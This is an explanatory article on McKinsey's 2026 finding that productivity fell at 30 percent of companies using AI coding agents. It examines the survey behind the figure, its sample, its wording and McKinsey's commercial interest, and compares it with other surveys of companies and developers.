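# McKinsey's finding that productivity fell at 30 percent of companies using AI coding agents

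## What McKinsey reported and what the terms mean

The consulting firm McKinsey & Company publishes a yearly review of the technologies it expects to matter most to companies. The 2026 edition, *McKinsey Technology Trends Outlook 2026* (Chui, Roberts and Catlin, 2026), came out on 15 September and covers 14 trends in 143 pages. One of them is "agentic software development", which means handing programming work to AI systems that carry it out over many steps. The press picked up the report's claim about this trend: in 30 percent of companies, "productivity fell after teams began using agentic AI tools."

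Chui and colleagues gave the figure while warning that companies that adopt these tools without a systematic approach can get unintended results. Almost everyone now seems to be "vibe coding", they wrote, which is slang for telling an AI what to build and accepting its code with little inspection. The figure alone doesn't show that careless adoption lowered productivity, though the context suggests it. Productivity fell after the tools arrived, and something else may have caused the fall.

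The news agency ANI opened its 20 September story with "nearly 30 per cent", although the passage it quoted further down says 30 percent without the "nearly". It also reported that investors had put more than $61 billion into companies in this field in the first half of 2026. Two days later, Gross (2026), in *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results*, a brief for the trade site CIO Dive, reported the 30 percent alongside the finding that most enterprises are exceeding their AI budgets. The three figures measure different things, and McKinsey obtained them in different ways, so they do not together show that companies are overspending on tools that slow them down while investors invest heavily, as the two stories may suggest.

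### One bug fix, from request to release

The "agentic AI tools" in McKinsey's sentence are coding agents. A *coding agent* is an AI system that plans a software task, edits files, runs tests and corrects its own errors over many steps. A person sets the goal and checks the result.

An online shop overcharges some customers. When a shopper enters a discount code and then removes an item from the basket, the site doesn't recalculate the discount. A customer complains, and someone in support files a bug report.

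People do the first part. A product manager decides that the fault is worth fixing this week. An engineer writes that the site should recalculate the discount whenever the basket changes, and passes this instruction to the agent.

The agent searches the shop's code for the files that compute the total. It writes a test that reproduces the complaint (add two items, enter the code, remove one) and runs it to confirm that it fails. Then it edits the calculation and runs all the shop's tests. If an old gift-card test now fails because the gift-card code depended on the faulty total, the agent uses the error message to revise its edit and runs all the tests again. It may repeat this a dozen times with nobody watching. Once every test passes, it opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that goes to review before anyone merges it into the main code.

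A human reviewer then reads the change and asks whether the customer should lose the discount if removing the item takes the basket below the discount's minimum spend. No test could settle that question. Nobody had written down the answer, so the agent implemented one of the two readings. The reviewer accepts it or sends the change back. After approval, someone decides when the fix goes out in the next *release*, the version of the software that users receive, and someone checks afterwards that the complaints have stopped.

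The *development cycle* consists of all these steps, from deciding what to build, through requirements, design, coding, review, testing and release, to maintenance. The agent in the example handled some of the steps in the middle.

A *coding assistant*, the earlier kind of tool, does much less. The engineer finds the faulty file herself and starts typing a fix. The assistant proposes the next line or block, which she accepts or ignores. She runs the tests, works out why the gift-card test broke, and opens the pull request. When she leaves her desk, work on the bug stops. The research firm Gartner describes the same shift across the market in *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, from code completion to agents that coordinate tasks across the whole delivery of software. The Italian trade publication ZeroUno, summarizing the Outlook, says agents can also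 deploy changes, a step beyond the example above.

Real teams already work much like the invented one. McKinsey's August 2026 article *Beyond the copilot* describes three teams at Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, that had agents take a bug report through to a draft pull request. Some companies leave agents running through a "night shift" and have people review the results by day. The better-performing companies in McKinsey's account let agents make low-risk, recurring fixes automatically, but keep an accountable human reviewer for changes to regulated data, security-sensitive code or anything that customers see. A change to the shop's checkout total would need such a reviewer, because customers see it.

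The human steps also affect how quickly the work gets done. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, and the programmer Martin Fowler brought senior technologists together in Switzerland in June 2026, and the first finding in Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) is that verification has replaced code generation as the bottleneck. Verification means checking that a change does what someone asked for and breaks nothing else. The finding is practitioners' opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the example reasonably well, since the agent's part might take twenty minutes while the question about minimum spend might sit in a reviewer's queue until Thursday.

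### Productivity is a ratio

*Productivity* is output divided by the input that went into making it, such as working features per hour of engineers' time. A count of output alone can therefore go up while productivity goes down. Take a made-up team in the month before it adopts a coding agent and in a month some time after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 10,000 | 20,000 | +100% |
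| Releases | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| Working features delivered | 8 | 9 | +12.5% |
| Engineers' hours | 400 | 500 | +25% |
| Features per 100 hours | 2.0 | 1.8 | −10% |

The team wrote twice as much code, but much of it was longer than it needed to be. Releases rose by half, to six, because two of them only repaired faults that earlier releases had introduced. Customers got one more feature than before, and the engineers spent 100 extra hours reading the agent's pull requests and redoing some of the work. A manager could correctly report a large gain by counting code, a smaller gain by counting releases, or a loss by dividing features by hours.

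In a passage that ANI quotes, Chui and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools raised coding activity by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Neither figure measures productivity, because neither is relative to hours worked or money spent. If the staff and their hours stayed the same, 30 percent more releases of equal value would be a large productivity gain.

McKinsey found that many companies do not count output and rely instead on the number of licenses, daily users or prompts, or on the share of code that AI generates. These measures show whether people use the tool, but the shop could score well on all of them without fixing the discount bug.

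The choice of input matters as much as the choice of output, because an agent costs money. Vendors bill for AI models by the *token*, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one, and an agent uses more tokens each time it rereads the files or an error message. McKinsey puts spending on tokens, computing and the operations around them at up to 20 percent of existing labor costs. If the team above delivered its nine features in the original 400 hours, its output per hour would rise by 12.5 percent. But if the AI bill added the full 20 percent to the cost of those hours, output per dollar would be 1.125 divided by 1.2, or about 0.94 of what it was, a fall of 6 percent. An executive asked about "productivity" could have either measure in mind, unless the questionnaire specifies which.

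### How McKinsey compiles the Outlook

The Outlook's general method could not have produced a productivity figure. For each trend, Chui and colleagues gathered data on search queries, news articles, patents, research publications, equity investment and job postings. They counted matches for keywords related to the trend, removed false hits, and scaled the counts from zero to one relative to the other trends. Patents and research were combined into an "innovation" score, and news and searches into an "interest" score, which they concede publicity campaigns can inflate. Based on interviews with experts, they also scored each trend's adoption from one (few organizations use the technology, and it remains largely unproven in business) to five (companies have deployed it throughout the organization).

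These six measures cover attention, invention, money, hiring and uptake, so a technology could rank first on all of them and still slow down the people who use it. Investment and hiring, at least, are booming in agentic software development. ANI reports that job postings in the field rose by 221 percent between 2024 and 2025. The postings come mainly from English-speaking countries and are limited evidence of everyday use. According to the Croatian business publication Lider, more than 75 percent of postings across the Outlook's four AI trends are for research and development jobs, a sign that companies are still largely experimenting.

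Agentic software development and AI for scientific discovery and engineering are new to the list this year. The first is only partly new, since editions before 2025 had a trend called "next-generation software development", which McKinsey merged into one broad AI category in the 2025 edition. Chui and colleagues give agentic software development a separate entry because, they say, AI has already fundamentally changed how people build software. This claim is about how much the work has changed, so it can be true even if the work has gone worse at some companies.

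### Where the three figures come from

| Headline figure | What McKinsey counted | Where it appears to originate | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity fell in 30 percent of companies | Leaders who said that their teams' productivity had fallen | May 2026 survey of product and engineering leaders (Relyea and colleagues) | How much the teams actually produced |
| Most companies exceed their AI budgets | Respondents who said that they had overspent | A separate McKinsey survey on AI spending (McKinsey Quarterly) | How much of the excess went on coding |
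| $61 billion of investment in the first half of 2026 | Share purchases, fundraising and acquisitions | PitchBook's records of deals (Chui and colleagues) | What companies spend on coding agents |

In the sentence that ANI quotes, Chui and colleagues credit the 30 percent only to "our research". The figure probably comes from *Beyond the copilot*, which Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues (2026) published on 21 August, less than four weeks before the Outlook. They reported that 30 percent of leaders in the May survey saw team productivity fall. The article also has the 25 percent of respondents with "meaningful" acceleration that Gross cites from the Outlook, and the estimate of almost a trillion dollars in possible gains from these tools that ZeroUno includes in its summary of the Outlook. Martin Harrysson, the McKinsey partner whom Gross quotes from the Outlook, co-wrote the article. The matching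 numbers and names make this a fairly safe inference. If it is right, the unit changed between the article and the Outlook, from 30 percent of the people who answered a survey to 30 percent of companies.

The budget claim has a looser connection to coding. Gross attributes it to the Outlook, but the six kinds of data he lists for the report don't include budget records. McKinsey had already published a similar finding in McKinsey Quarterly's *The cost of intelligence*, where 93 percent of respondents to a company survey said they were exceeding their AI budgets. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, a one-chart summary, dates that article to 20 July 2026. The Outlook may well repeat the July result. Either way, the respondents were describing all their AI spending. CIO Dive's summary line says that businesses are overrunning their budgets "as software teams rely more heavily on automated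 coding", which could lead readers to blame the coding agents. The July article lists employees who build applications with AI as one of several causes, along with new vendor pricing and users who pick expensive models by default.

Of the three figures, only the $61 billion comes from the Outlook's regular method. PitchBook, a financial data company, records venture capital rounds, private equity deals, stock market listings and acquisitions, and Chui and colleagues added up those involving companies linked to the trend. ZeroUno gives the total for all of 2025 as $4.9 billion. Most of the increase comes from the $60 billion acquisition of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Doubling the half-year figure to estimate 2026 would assume another acquisition of that size, and Lider relays the caution that the Outlook's full-year projections are only indicative. The total excludes companies' own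 capital and operating expenditure, such as a bank's spending on coding agents for its engineers.

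## The survey behind the 30 percent figure

In May 2026 McKinsey surveyed 334 people in product management and software engineering. They work across five regions, in technology, finance, retail, healthcare, manufacturing and other industries. In *Beyond the copilot*, Relyea and colleagues call them "product and engineering leaders", though only 173 held the rank of director or above. McKinsey also ran a separate analysis of 198 software engineers. If both groups come from the same 334 people, at least 37 people must belong to both, since 173 and 198 add up to 371.

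| Who answered | Number of people | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and above | 173 | 25 percent were top accelerators; 30 percent said that team productivity had fallen |
| Software engineers | 198 | About 80 percent averaged a gain of roughly 3 percent; the top 20 percent averaged 55 percent |
| Respondents across all kinds of product work | Up to 334 | Average time savings of 11.8 percent; 6.2 percent less rework |

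McKinsey calls a respondent a *top accelerator* if they say that more than a quarter of their teams at least doubled their productivity. *Rework* is time people spend correcting or redoing work they thought they had finished. Every result in the table is a *self-report*, which is the respondent's own estimate of an effect rather than a measurement.

### About 52 people

The 30 percent seems to refer to the 173 respondents who were directors or above, which would be about 52 people. Relyea and colleagues tie the 25 percent to that group, then give the 30 percent in the next sentence without naming the group again. But their footnote lists both sample sizes, so the 30 percent could conceivably refer to all 334 respondents, which would be about 100 people.

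Chance alone could move the 30 percent figure by several percentage points. If McKinsey had drawn its 173 directors at random, the standard error would be the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 173, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, would run from about 23 to 37 percent. For all 334 respondents, it would run from 25 to 35 percent.

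The comparison with the top accelerators is also uncertain. They make up 25 percent of the 173 respondents, or about 43 people, nine fewer than reported a fall. In a sample this size, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the survey can't establish whether falls are more common than widespread doubling.

The interval assumes a random sample, which McKinsey probably didn't have. Relyea and colleagues give the respondents' regions and industries but don't explain how the firm found them. It could have used a commercial panel, a mailing list or its own clients. Companies that hire consultants to fix their software departments may have more trouble than most, and people who agree to answer questions about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues. The interval doesn't account for either bias, and the two would push the result in opposite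 directions.

### What the leaders may have meant by a fall

Relyea and colleagues describe the answers but don't give the wording of the question in the text or the accompanying research note. They also don't report how much productivity fell. A director whose teams slowed by 2 percent apparently counts the same as one whose teams slowed by 40 percent.

The two headline results therefore have different thresholds. A director counts as a top accelerator only if more than a quarter of their teams doubled their productivity, but a fall seems to count at any size. A director whose teams all improved by 40 percent would be in neither group, although most companies would be pleased with that result. If nobody gave both answers, 45 percent of the directors, about 78 people, were in neither group, and some of them may have seen large gains while others saw none.

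Relyea and colleagues don't specify the period of comparison either. Directors may have compared the present with the month before their teams adopted AI, with the previous year, or with a general memory of the past. A team three weeks into using a new tool is still learning it, so a fall in productivity at that point is weak evidence of how the team will do a year later.

"Team productivity" is ambiguous too. Among top accelerators, the median team shrank from about ten people to seven after adopting AI. Suppose a team of ten delivered 20 features a quarter and, after shrinking to seven, delivers 17. Its output has fallen by 15 percent, but output per person has risen by about 21 percent, from 2.0 to 2.4 features. Its director could honestly report a fall or a gain, depending on how the question defined productivity. It also isn't clear whether a director with eight teams should report a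 fall when one of them slows down, when most do, or only when the average drops.

A survey's wording can determine whether it finds any declines in productivity. BCG (2025), a rival consultancy, asked what "percentage improvement" respondents had seen in software development productivity. The lowest band in its chart is "<5%", so a director whose teams had slowed down would be grouped with one whose teams had gained 3 percent. McKinsey let respondents report a decline, which may be partly why its figure drew attention.

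### From reported falls to a claim about companies

According to the article, 30 percent "reported" a fall in team productivity. By September, the Outlook, as quoted by ANI, stated that productivity "fell" in 30 percent of companies after their teams began using agentic AI tools. If the figure comes from the May survey, as seems likely, that statement is stronger than the survey supports.

The Outlook describes a share of respondents as a share of companies. That would be accurate if each director came from a different company and answered for all of it, but Relyea and colleagues don't say so. Two directors at the same bank would count as two companies. A director who runs six of the bank's 200 software teams may know very little about the other 194, but if productivity fell in those six, the Outlook's wording would make the bank a company where productivity fell. A reader could even take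 that to mean the productivity of all the bank's employees, including its tellers.

The 30 percent figure can only apply to companies whose teams use AI coding agents, not to companies in general, many of which haven't gone far with these tools. *The state of AI in 2026*, another McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about two in ten organizations were scaling coding agents, as were 31 percent of larger enterprises. The two surveys don't conflict, because companies can try agents in a few teams without scaling them.

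The Outlook also names a narrower kind of tool than Relyea and colleagues do, since they introduce their result as a finding about "AI acceleration". Some respondents' organizations had adopted AI tools without building them into their workflows, and those tools may have included coding assistants as well as agents. However, McKinsey's name for the survey contains the word "agentic", so the questionnaire may have been more specific than the article.

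The word "reported" is also missing, which turns an estimate into a fact. People can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work. State of AI's *McKinsey's AI Developer Productivity Research*, one writer's critique of McKinsey's earlier studies, cites a trial in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. If directors are similarly optimistic, more than 30 percent of teams could have slowed down, because some directors would have missed a fall in productivity.

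Directors, however, are judging other people's work, often against a target. A director who promised the board doubled productivity and got a 5 percent gain might remember the year as a decline. Relyea and colleagues also found that organizations with little acceleration rely disproportionately on measures of tool use rather than results. The directors who reported falls probably work mostly in such organizations. If so, many of them had little data for judging whether productivity had fallen.

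Finally, most readers will take the word "after" to mean that the tools caused the fall. ANI kept the word and added that the figure was "revealing operational hurdles" in the adoption of autonomous coding systems, which treats the fall as an effect of adopting them. The causal reading was already in the article by Relyea and colleagues. In its summary, they write that some organizations are seeing "negative returns", and a return is something an investment produces.

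To support that reading, McKinsey would need to know how many directors would have reported a fall without AI. Teams lose experienced people, take on harder projects and reorganize whether or not they use AI. Suppose that 20 percent of directors would report a fall in an ordinary year. AI could then account for the other ten percentage points. If the ordinary share were 30 percent, AI would have made no difference to the number of falls. These shares are invented, and Relyea and colleagues report no comparison group of teams without AI from which to estimate the real one.

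### Whether the survey's results fit together

The engineers' answers seem to contradict the directors'. Most engineers reported small productivity gains and some reported very large ones, while nearly a third of directors reported a fall.

Averages can hide losses, however. If 80 out of 100 engineers average a 3 percent gain, 30 of those 80 could still have become 10 percent less productive, as long as the other 50 gained an average of 10.8 percent. A team might also deliver less even though each engineer writes code faster, if the extra code piles up waiting for review.

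With 80 percent of the engineers at a 3 percent gain and 20 percent at 55 percent, their mean gain is 13.4 percent. The time savings in the survey imply almost exactly the same gain. If work takes 11.8 percent less time, a person can do 1 ÷ 0.882, or about 1.134, times as much in the same hours. McKinsey may have calculated the engineers' gains from their time savings, in which case the match only shows that its sums are consistent. Otherwise the match could be a coincidence, because the time savings also cover work such as customer research.

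McKinsey's published figures don't show how many engineers would have to report a loss to produce these averages, but a bell curve gives a rough estimate. If the top fifth average 55 percent and everyone else averages 3 percent, the curve has a mean of 13.4 percent and a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. About a third of engineers on that curve would be below zero, close to the 30 percent of directors who reported a fall.

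This match is weak evidence. Gains probably have a long upper tail, with a few people reporting enormous improvements, in which case fewer engineers would have become less productive. The directors were also judging teams, in which one engineer's loss can offset another's gain. Still, the exercise shows that productivity could fall for nearly a third of respondents while the average gain was healthy. Every engineer could even have gained the same 13.4 percent, if their estimates were off by about 30 points in either direction.

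The top accelerators' results are harder to reconcile with the engineers' answers. In the same example of 100 engineers, spread evenly over the directors' teams and each gaining as much as their team, the top 20 gain 1,100 percentage points between them (20 × 55). A quarter of directors are top accelerators. If slightly more than a quarter of their teams doubled, six or seven engineers would have gained 100 percent each, which fits within the 1,100 points. But if half of those teams had doubled, 12.5 engineers would have gained 100 percent each, for a total of 1,250 points, more than the whole top fifth reported. Either most top accelerators only just passed the threshold, or directors saw larger gains than engineers did. The two groups may also come from different companies.

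The results on rework fit less well with a widespread fall in productivity. Relyea and colleagues use them to argue that speed is improving faster than quality, since time savings (11.8 percent) exceed the reduction in rework (6.2 percent). But on average, respondents said that they both worked faster and had less to redo. The article calls the gap "even wider" for development work, which respondents said took 11.2 percent less time and needed 6.8 percent less rework. That gap is actually narrower, at 4.4 points instead of 5.6. The error is small, but the comparison does not support the worry that speed is outrunning quality in development work.

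McKinsey's earlier article *Unlocking the value of AI in software development*, published in November 2025, drew on a survey of nearly 300 publicly traded companies. It put the highest performers' improvement in team productivity at 16 to 30 percent. The gap between top and bottom performers was 15 percentage points. If that gap applies to productivity, even the bottom performers on average stayed level or gained. The article didn't mention any falls. More than 90 percent of the software teams used AI for tasks such as testing, and saved an average of six hours a week. That is 15 percent of a 40-hour week, more than the 11.8 percent that respondents reported in May.

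The two surveys can't show whether results got worse over the winter. The November article covered publicly traded companies and defined its best performers differently, and a question about improvement on four measures may leave less room to report a decline than whatever McKinsey asked in May. State of AI also faults the November survey for presenting senior leaders' estimates as measured gains, an objection that also applies to the declines reported in May.

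### The almost trillion-dollar estimate

Relyea and colleagues also use the engineers' answers to estimate what it would be worth if the rest caught up with the top fifth. They put the number of software engineers worldwide at roughly 30 million and assume that each costs an employer about $85,000 a year, including overheads. The result is about $0.8 trillion, which they call an "almost trillion-dollar opportunity". Chui and colleagues repeat the estimate in the Outlook, where they make it conditional on companies applying agentic development successfully.

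Multiplying out the figures gives a larger total than McKinsey's. Eighty percent of 30 million engineers is 24 million. Going from a 3 percent gain to a 55 percent gain adds 52 percentage points, and 52 percent of $85,000 is $44,200. Multiplied by 24 million, that comes to about $1.06 trillion. The notes include the sample size and the sources for the number of engineers, but no explanation of why McKinsey's total is a quarter lower.

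McKinsey may have valued the hours saved rather than the additional output. An engineer whose output rises from 1.03 to 1.55 times its old level could produce the earlier amount in about 66 percent of the time. The employer would save 34 percent of $85,000, or roughly $28,500. Across 24 million engineers this makes $0.68 trillion, which is too low. McKinsey may instead have subtracted the cost of the AI, though Relyea and colleagues don't mention a deduction. Spending equal to about 13 percent of labor costs would bring $1.06 trillion down to $0.8 trillion. The same article says that such spending can reach 20 percent, which would leave only about $0.65 trillion.

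The estimate depends on survey answers from the top fifth of 198 engineers, about 40 people, and assumes that 24 million others can match what those 40 said about themselves. Relyea and colleagues call this a conservative target because leading teams already exceed a twofold gain. That suggests large gains are possible for some teams, but it is weak evidence that everyone will achieve them, including engineers who maintain old banking systems or software for medical devices.

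Any group of people who estimate their own gains will also have a top fifth, even if they all gained equally, and many people in it will have overestimated. As the bell-curve example shows, errors of about 30 points could produce the entire difference between 3 and 55 percent, in which case the other 80 percent wouldn't be behind at all. Some of the spread surely reflects differences in skill, tools and type of work, but the survey can't separate those from error.

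The calculation also values additional output at what the engineers cost, which makes sense only if employers have a use for 50 percent more software. Some do, because they have long lists of features waiting to be built. But an insurer that needs only one claims system gains little from the extra output, and would save money only by cutting staff or moving them to other work.

### McKinsey's commercial interest

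Relyea and colleagues say that the leading companies differ from the rest in how well they redesign their workflows, roles and controls around AI, not in their technology. McKinsey sells help with that redesign. It has also announced a collaboration with Cursor, the coding-tool maker that accounts for most of the $61 billion investment figure. Cursor provides the platform, and McKinsey redesigns the client's development work around it and builds its own agents to use on it. Martin Harrysson, who co-wrote the survey article, argues in the announcement for combining Cursor's tool with changes to how the whole enterprise builds software.

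McKinsey also has ties to one of the article's success stories. Relyea and colleagues present Sonar as an example of what redesign can achieve, and McKinsey's *Rethinking software development* describes how Sonar worked with the firm on that redesign. Sonar's chief executive also appears in McKinsey's *Capturing AI’s full value*, which argues that companies need to change the whole development cycle and not just adopt tools. Sonar's results may still be accurate, but the example comes from a client, and a consultancy has little reason to publicize projects that went badly.

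McKinsey's defenders could reply that the firm sells AI projects and could have left out a finding of falling productivity if it only wanted to promote the technology. The survey, in which 30 percent of directors reported a decline, contrasts with a podcast from McKinsey's own webinar series, where one speaker, Levin, talked of "20 times software development productivity", according to Lokmat Times. McKinsey also has some financial reason to care whether projects work, because about a quarter of its global fees come from pricing tied to outcomes, according to Hunt Scanlon's *McKinsey Continues to Deliver Value; It Just Charges Differently for it Now*.

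The reply has some force, but it is wrong about what McKinsey sells, which is help with reorganizing teams. Few companies would need that help if buying coding agents were enough to make every company more productive, and if every company lost productivity, the agents would have few buyers. The survey article describes the best market for redesign work, in which some companies double their productivity, others become less productive, and the difference comes from something a consultant can teach.

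This gives more reason to doubt McKinsey's explanation of the productivity falls than the number of them. Bias could affect either, but the count came from respondents, while the link between redesign and success depends on how McKinsey grouped their answers and which cases it chose to describe. McKinsey also didn't need the falls to promote redesign. In November 2025 it was already recommending a complete overhaul of processes, roles and ways of working, based on a survey article that mentioned only gains.

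## What other surveys of companies and developers find

None of the seven surveys below finds productivity losses as widespread as the 30 percent of companies McKinsey reports. This is weaker evidence against McKinsey's figure than it may seem, because most of the surveys' headline results count only gains. The exception is a study of executives in four countries, whose results imply that at most about 5 percent of the executives saw AI lower their company's productivity.

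### Executives at nearly 6,000 firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports a survey of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives rated how adopting AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years by choosing one of five answers, from a rise of more than 5 percent to a fall of more than 5 percent.

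On average, 89 percent reported no effect. The share was 91 percent in the US and Germany, 89 percent in the UK and 79 percent in Australia. Press accounts differ partly because the paper changed. Yotzov and colleagues put the share at "over 80%" in the abstract of the first version and at "nine-in-ten" in the abstract of the March 2026 revision. Rogelberg (2026) put it at "nearly 90%" in a Fortune story, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*. The headline describes the respondents loosely, since about 64 percent of the UK panel are finance directors and only 14 percent are chief executives.

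The remaining 11 percent leaned towards gains, and the average effect limits how many could have reported a fall. To calculate that average, Yotzov and colleagues counted a large effect as 7.5 percent and a small one as 2.5 percent, which gave a gain of 0.29 percent. Among 100 executives, the effects would therefore add up to 29 percentage points. The number of falls, N, is highest if every gain was large and every fall was small:

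7.5 × (11 − N) − 2.5 × N = 29, so N = 5.35

Rounding in the published figures could raise this to nearly 6 percent. The true share is probably lower. If gains and falls both averaged 4 percent in size, only about 2 percent of executives would have reported a fall.

Some of these firms don't use AI, but 69 percent do, so even if every non-user answered "no effect", at most about 8 percent of users could have reported a fall in productivity. For the next three years, 60 percent of executives predicted no effect on productivity, 25 percent a small gain and 12 percent a large one, so only about 3 percent could have predicted a fall of any size.

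The sample is also much better than McKinsey's appears to be. The US and UK teams recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them. Over the past decade, the sales and employment figures these two panels reported have closely followed national statistics.

Even so, the study doesn't refute the 30 percent figure, because sales per employee is a poor measure of what software teams produce. If an insurer had 2,000 employees, 100 of them programmers, and the programmers became 20 percent less productive, it would lose the equivalent of 20 people's work, or 1 percent of its workforce. It might still sell as many policies as before, and its finance director could reasonably answer that AI had made no difference, even if every software team had slowed down.

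The three-year period is also a problem because it starts around the end of 2022, well before coding agents were in wide use, and ends before McKinsey's May 2026 survey. An executive whose programmers struggled with a new agent in the autumn would have had to weigh that against all the other effects of AI at the company since 2022.

The UK results by industry are slightly more informative. Information and communications, which includes software companies, had the largest average gain of 14 industries, at 0.8 percent, and no industry had an average loss. Some companies may still have had losses, but if AI had reduced productivity across much of the software industry, the effect should have been easiest to see in this industry's average.

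### Personal productivity and company profit

For McKinsey's other 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. Eighty percent of respondents who use AI in their roles said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organization's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same as in 2025.

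The 80 percent are the respondents who selected "improves my productivity" from a list of experiences. The list includes six bad experiences, such as mental fatigue and feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, but not lower productivity. The results therefore don't show how many of the other 20 percent slowed down. About 72 percent of those who answered this question were executives or senior managers, and they worked in every part of their companies, so most respondents weren't programmers describing their code.

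The 37 percent figure has a similar gap, because the other 63 percent may include organizations that lost money on AI, those where it made no difference, and respondents who didn't know.

The survey's questions about particular business functions are more relevant to the 30 percent claim. Among respondents whose organizations use AI in software engineering, about 33 percent said that it had cut costs there over the past year, and 31 percent said that it had raised revenue. Tinkoff and colleagues left the other possible answers out of their charts: that costs had risen, that revenue had fallen, "no change" and "don't know". The omitted answers would be a useful check on the May survey, since a company where coding agents lowered productivity would probably have seen its software costs rise.

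People may be right about their own work despite the gap between 80 and 37 percent. A manager who writes a report in one hour instead of two is more productive at that task, but her company's profit rises only if she spends the spare hour on something that earns or saves money, and if the benefit exceeds the cost of the AI.

A measure of team productivity would also leave out some benefits of coding agents. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with agentic coding tools. The saving would show up in the purchasing budget, while the engineering team would have extra software to maintain and its director might see slower progress on everything else.

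About one in five respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their organization's use of AI, and about one in ten said this of coding agents in particular. Cost limits on coding agents were more common among respondents who reported strong results from AI. Of the 6 percent who credited AI with "significant" value and at least 5 percent of operating profit, 18 percent reported such limits, compared with 6 percent of the others. Companies that find the agents useful probably run them more and so reach their budget limits sooner.

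### What developers report about their own work

Developers mostly report gains too, along with more checking. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, received 28,945 valid responses to its 2026 survey. According to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, 73 percent of developers who regularly use AI said their overall productivity had risen, and 76 percent said they coded faster. More than half of the employed developers who use coding agents said agents had helped with over 60 percent of their development tasks in the past month.

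However, 58 percent said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42 percent said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. If the same group answered both questions, at least 31 percent reported both higher productivity and more time reviewing (73 + 58 − 100). Both can be true, since a developer who saves two hours of writing and spends an extra hour on review still saves an hour overall. If a colleague does the review instead, the colleague may lose that hour.

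A Sonar survey published in January 2026, covering more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year, also found a heavy burden of checking. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that 95 percent spend time reviewing or fixing AI code and that 38 percent find it more work to review than code written by people. Sonar (2026) concluded that faster code generation had not led to the "massive productivity gains many expected". Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if companies see verification as the main problem. Yet even Sonar describes developers gaining less than they hoped, which is different from losing productivity.

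Only one of these surveys found lower productivity among some users of AI. Rogelberg reports that BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers, who said they were more productive when they used up to three AI tools. Among those who used four or more, self-reported productivity "plummeted". The survey covers all kinds of work, and it compares different people rather than the same people before and after they added tools, so those with four or more may have reported lower productivity because their jobs were more fragmented. But a company that gave its engineers a new agent on top of three existing tools might see a similar drop.

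### Distrust and productivity

In the Outlook, Chui and colleagues also report that 46 percent of developers distrust the accuracy of AI tools, 33 percent trust it and 3 percent trust it highly. These figures come from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), an annual poll by the question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey had more than 49,000 responses, and Stack Overflow announced the results in July 2025, over a year before the Outlook came out.

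The 3 percent are part of the 33 percent, and about 21 percent neither trusted nor distrusted the tools. Stack Overflow has also given other totals for trust in 2025. ADTmag (2026), a trade publication for developers, quotes Stack Overflow's analysis that trust had fallen to 29 percent, while Stack Overflow's 2026 results page lists 31 percent for 2025. The differences are small and may come from counting different groups of respondents.

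Low trust in AI tools doesn't show that they lower productivity. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that in the same 2025 survey, 52 percent of developers, and 69 percent of those who used agents, said AI had made them more productive. If the same people answered the questions on trust and productivity, at least 19 percent reported a gain without saying they trusted the tools' accuracy (52 percent minus the 33 percent who said they did).

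An engineer can have good reason to distrust an agent and still work faster with it. Suppose that she needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand. An agent proposes a fix, which takes her ten minutes to check, and one fix in five is wrong, in which case she fixes the bug by hand. Her average time is 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 22 minutes, so she works almost three times as fast with the agent. If checking took 50 minutes instead, her average would be 62 minutes and the agent would slow her down slightly, even though she would distrust it no more than before.

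ADTmag reports that 66 percent of developers surveyed in 2025 complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Almost-right code takes time to fix because the engineer has to read it closely to find the fault. These figures count complaints and don't measure whether the tools save time overall.

Developers who distrust AI code but don't check it would be a bigger worry. In Sonar's survey, 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Someone else may check the code later, and some of it may be for throwaway prototypes. Otherwise, developers will have to rework the faulty code.

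Trust appears to have risen sharply in 2026, though most of the rise may come from a new question. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 covered trust:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust AI output when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
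| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 figures for trust in AI aren't comparable. It reported a huge increase, from 31 to 87 percent, but got the 87 percent by adding up the four answers that express some form of trust. A developer who checks every line might have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her opinion or her habits. The share with a favorable view of AI tools rose only from 60 to 62 percent, which would be odd if trust had nearly tripled.

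The share of developers who distrust AI varies across surveys with how "distrust" is defined. It is 96 percent if the word means less than full trust, 46 percent if it means doubt about accuracy, and 12 percent if it means no trust for most tasks.

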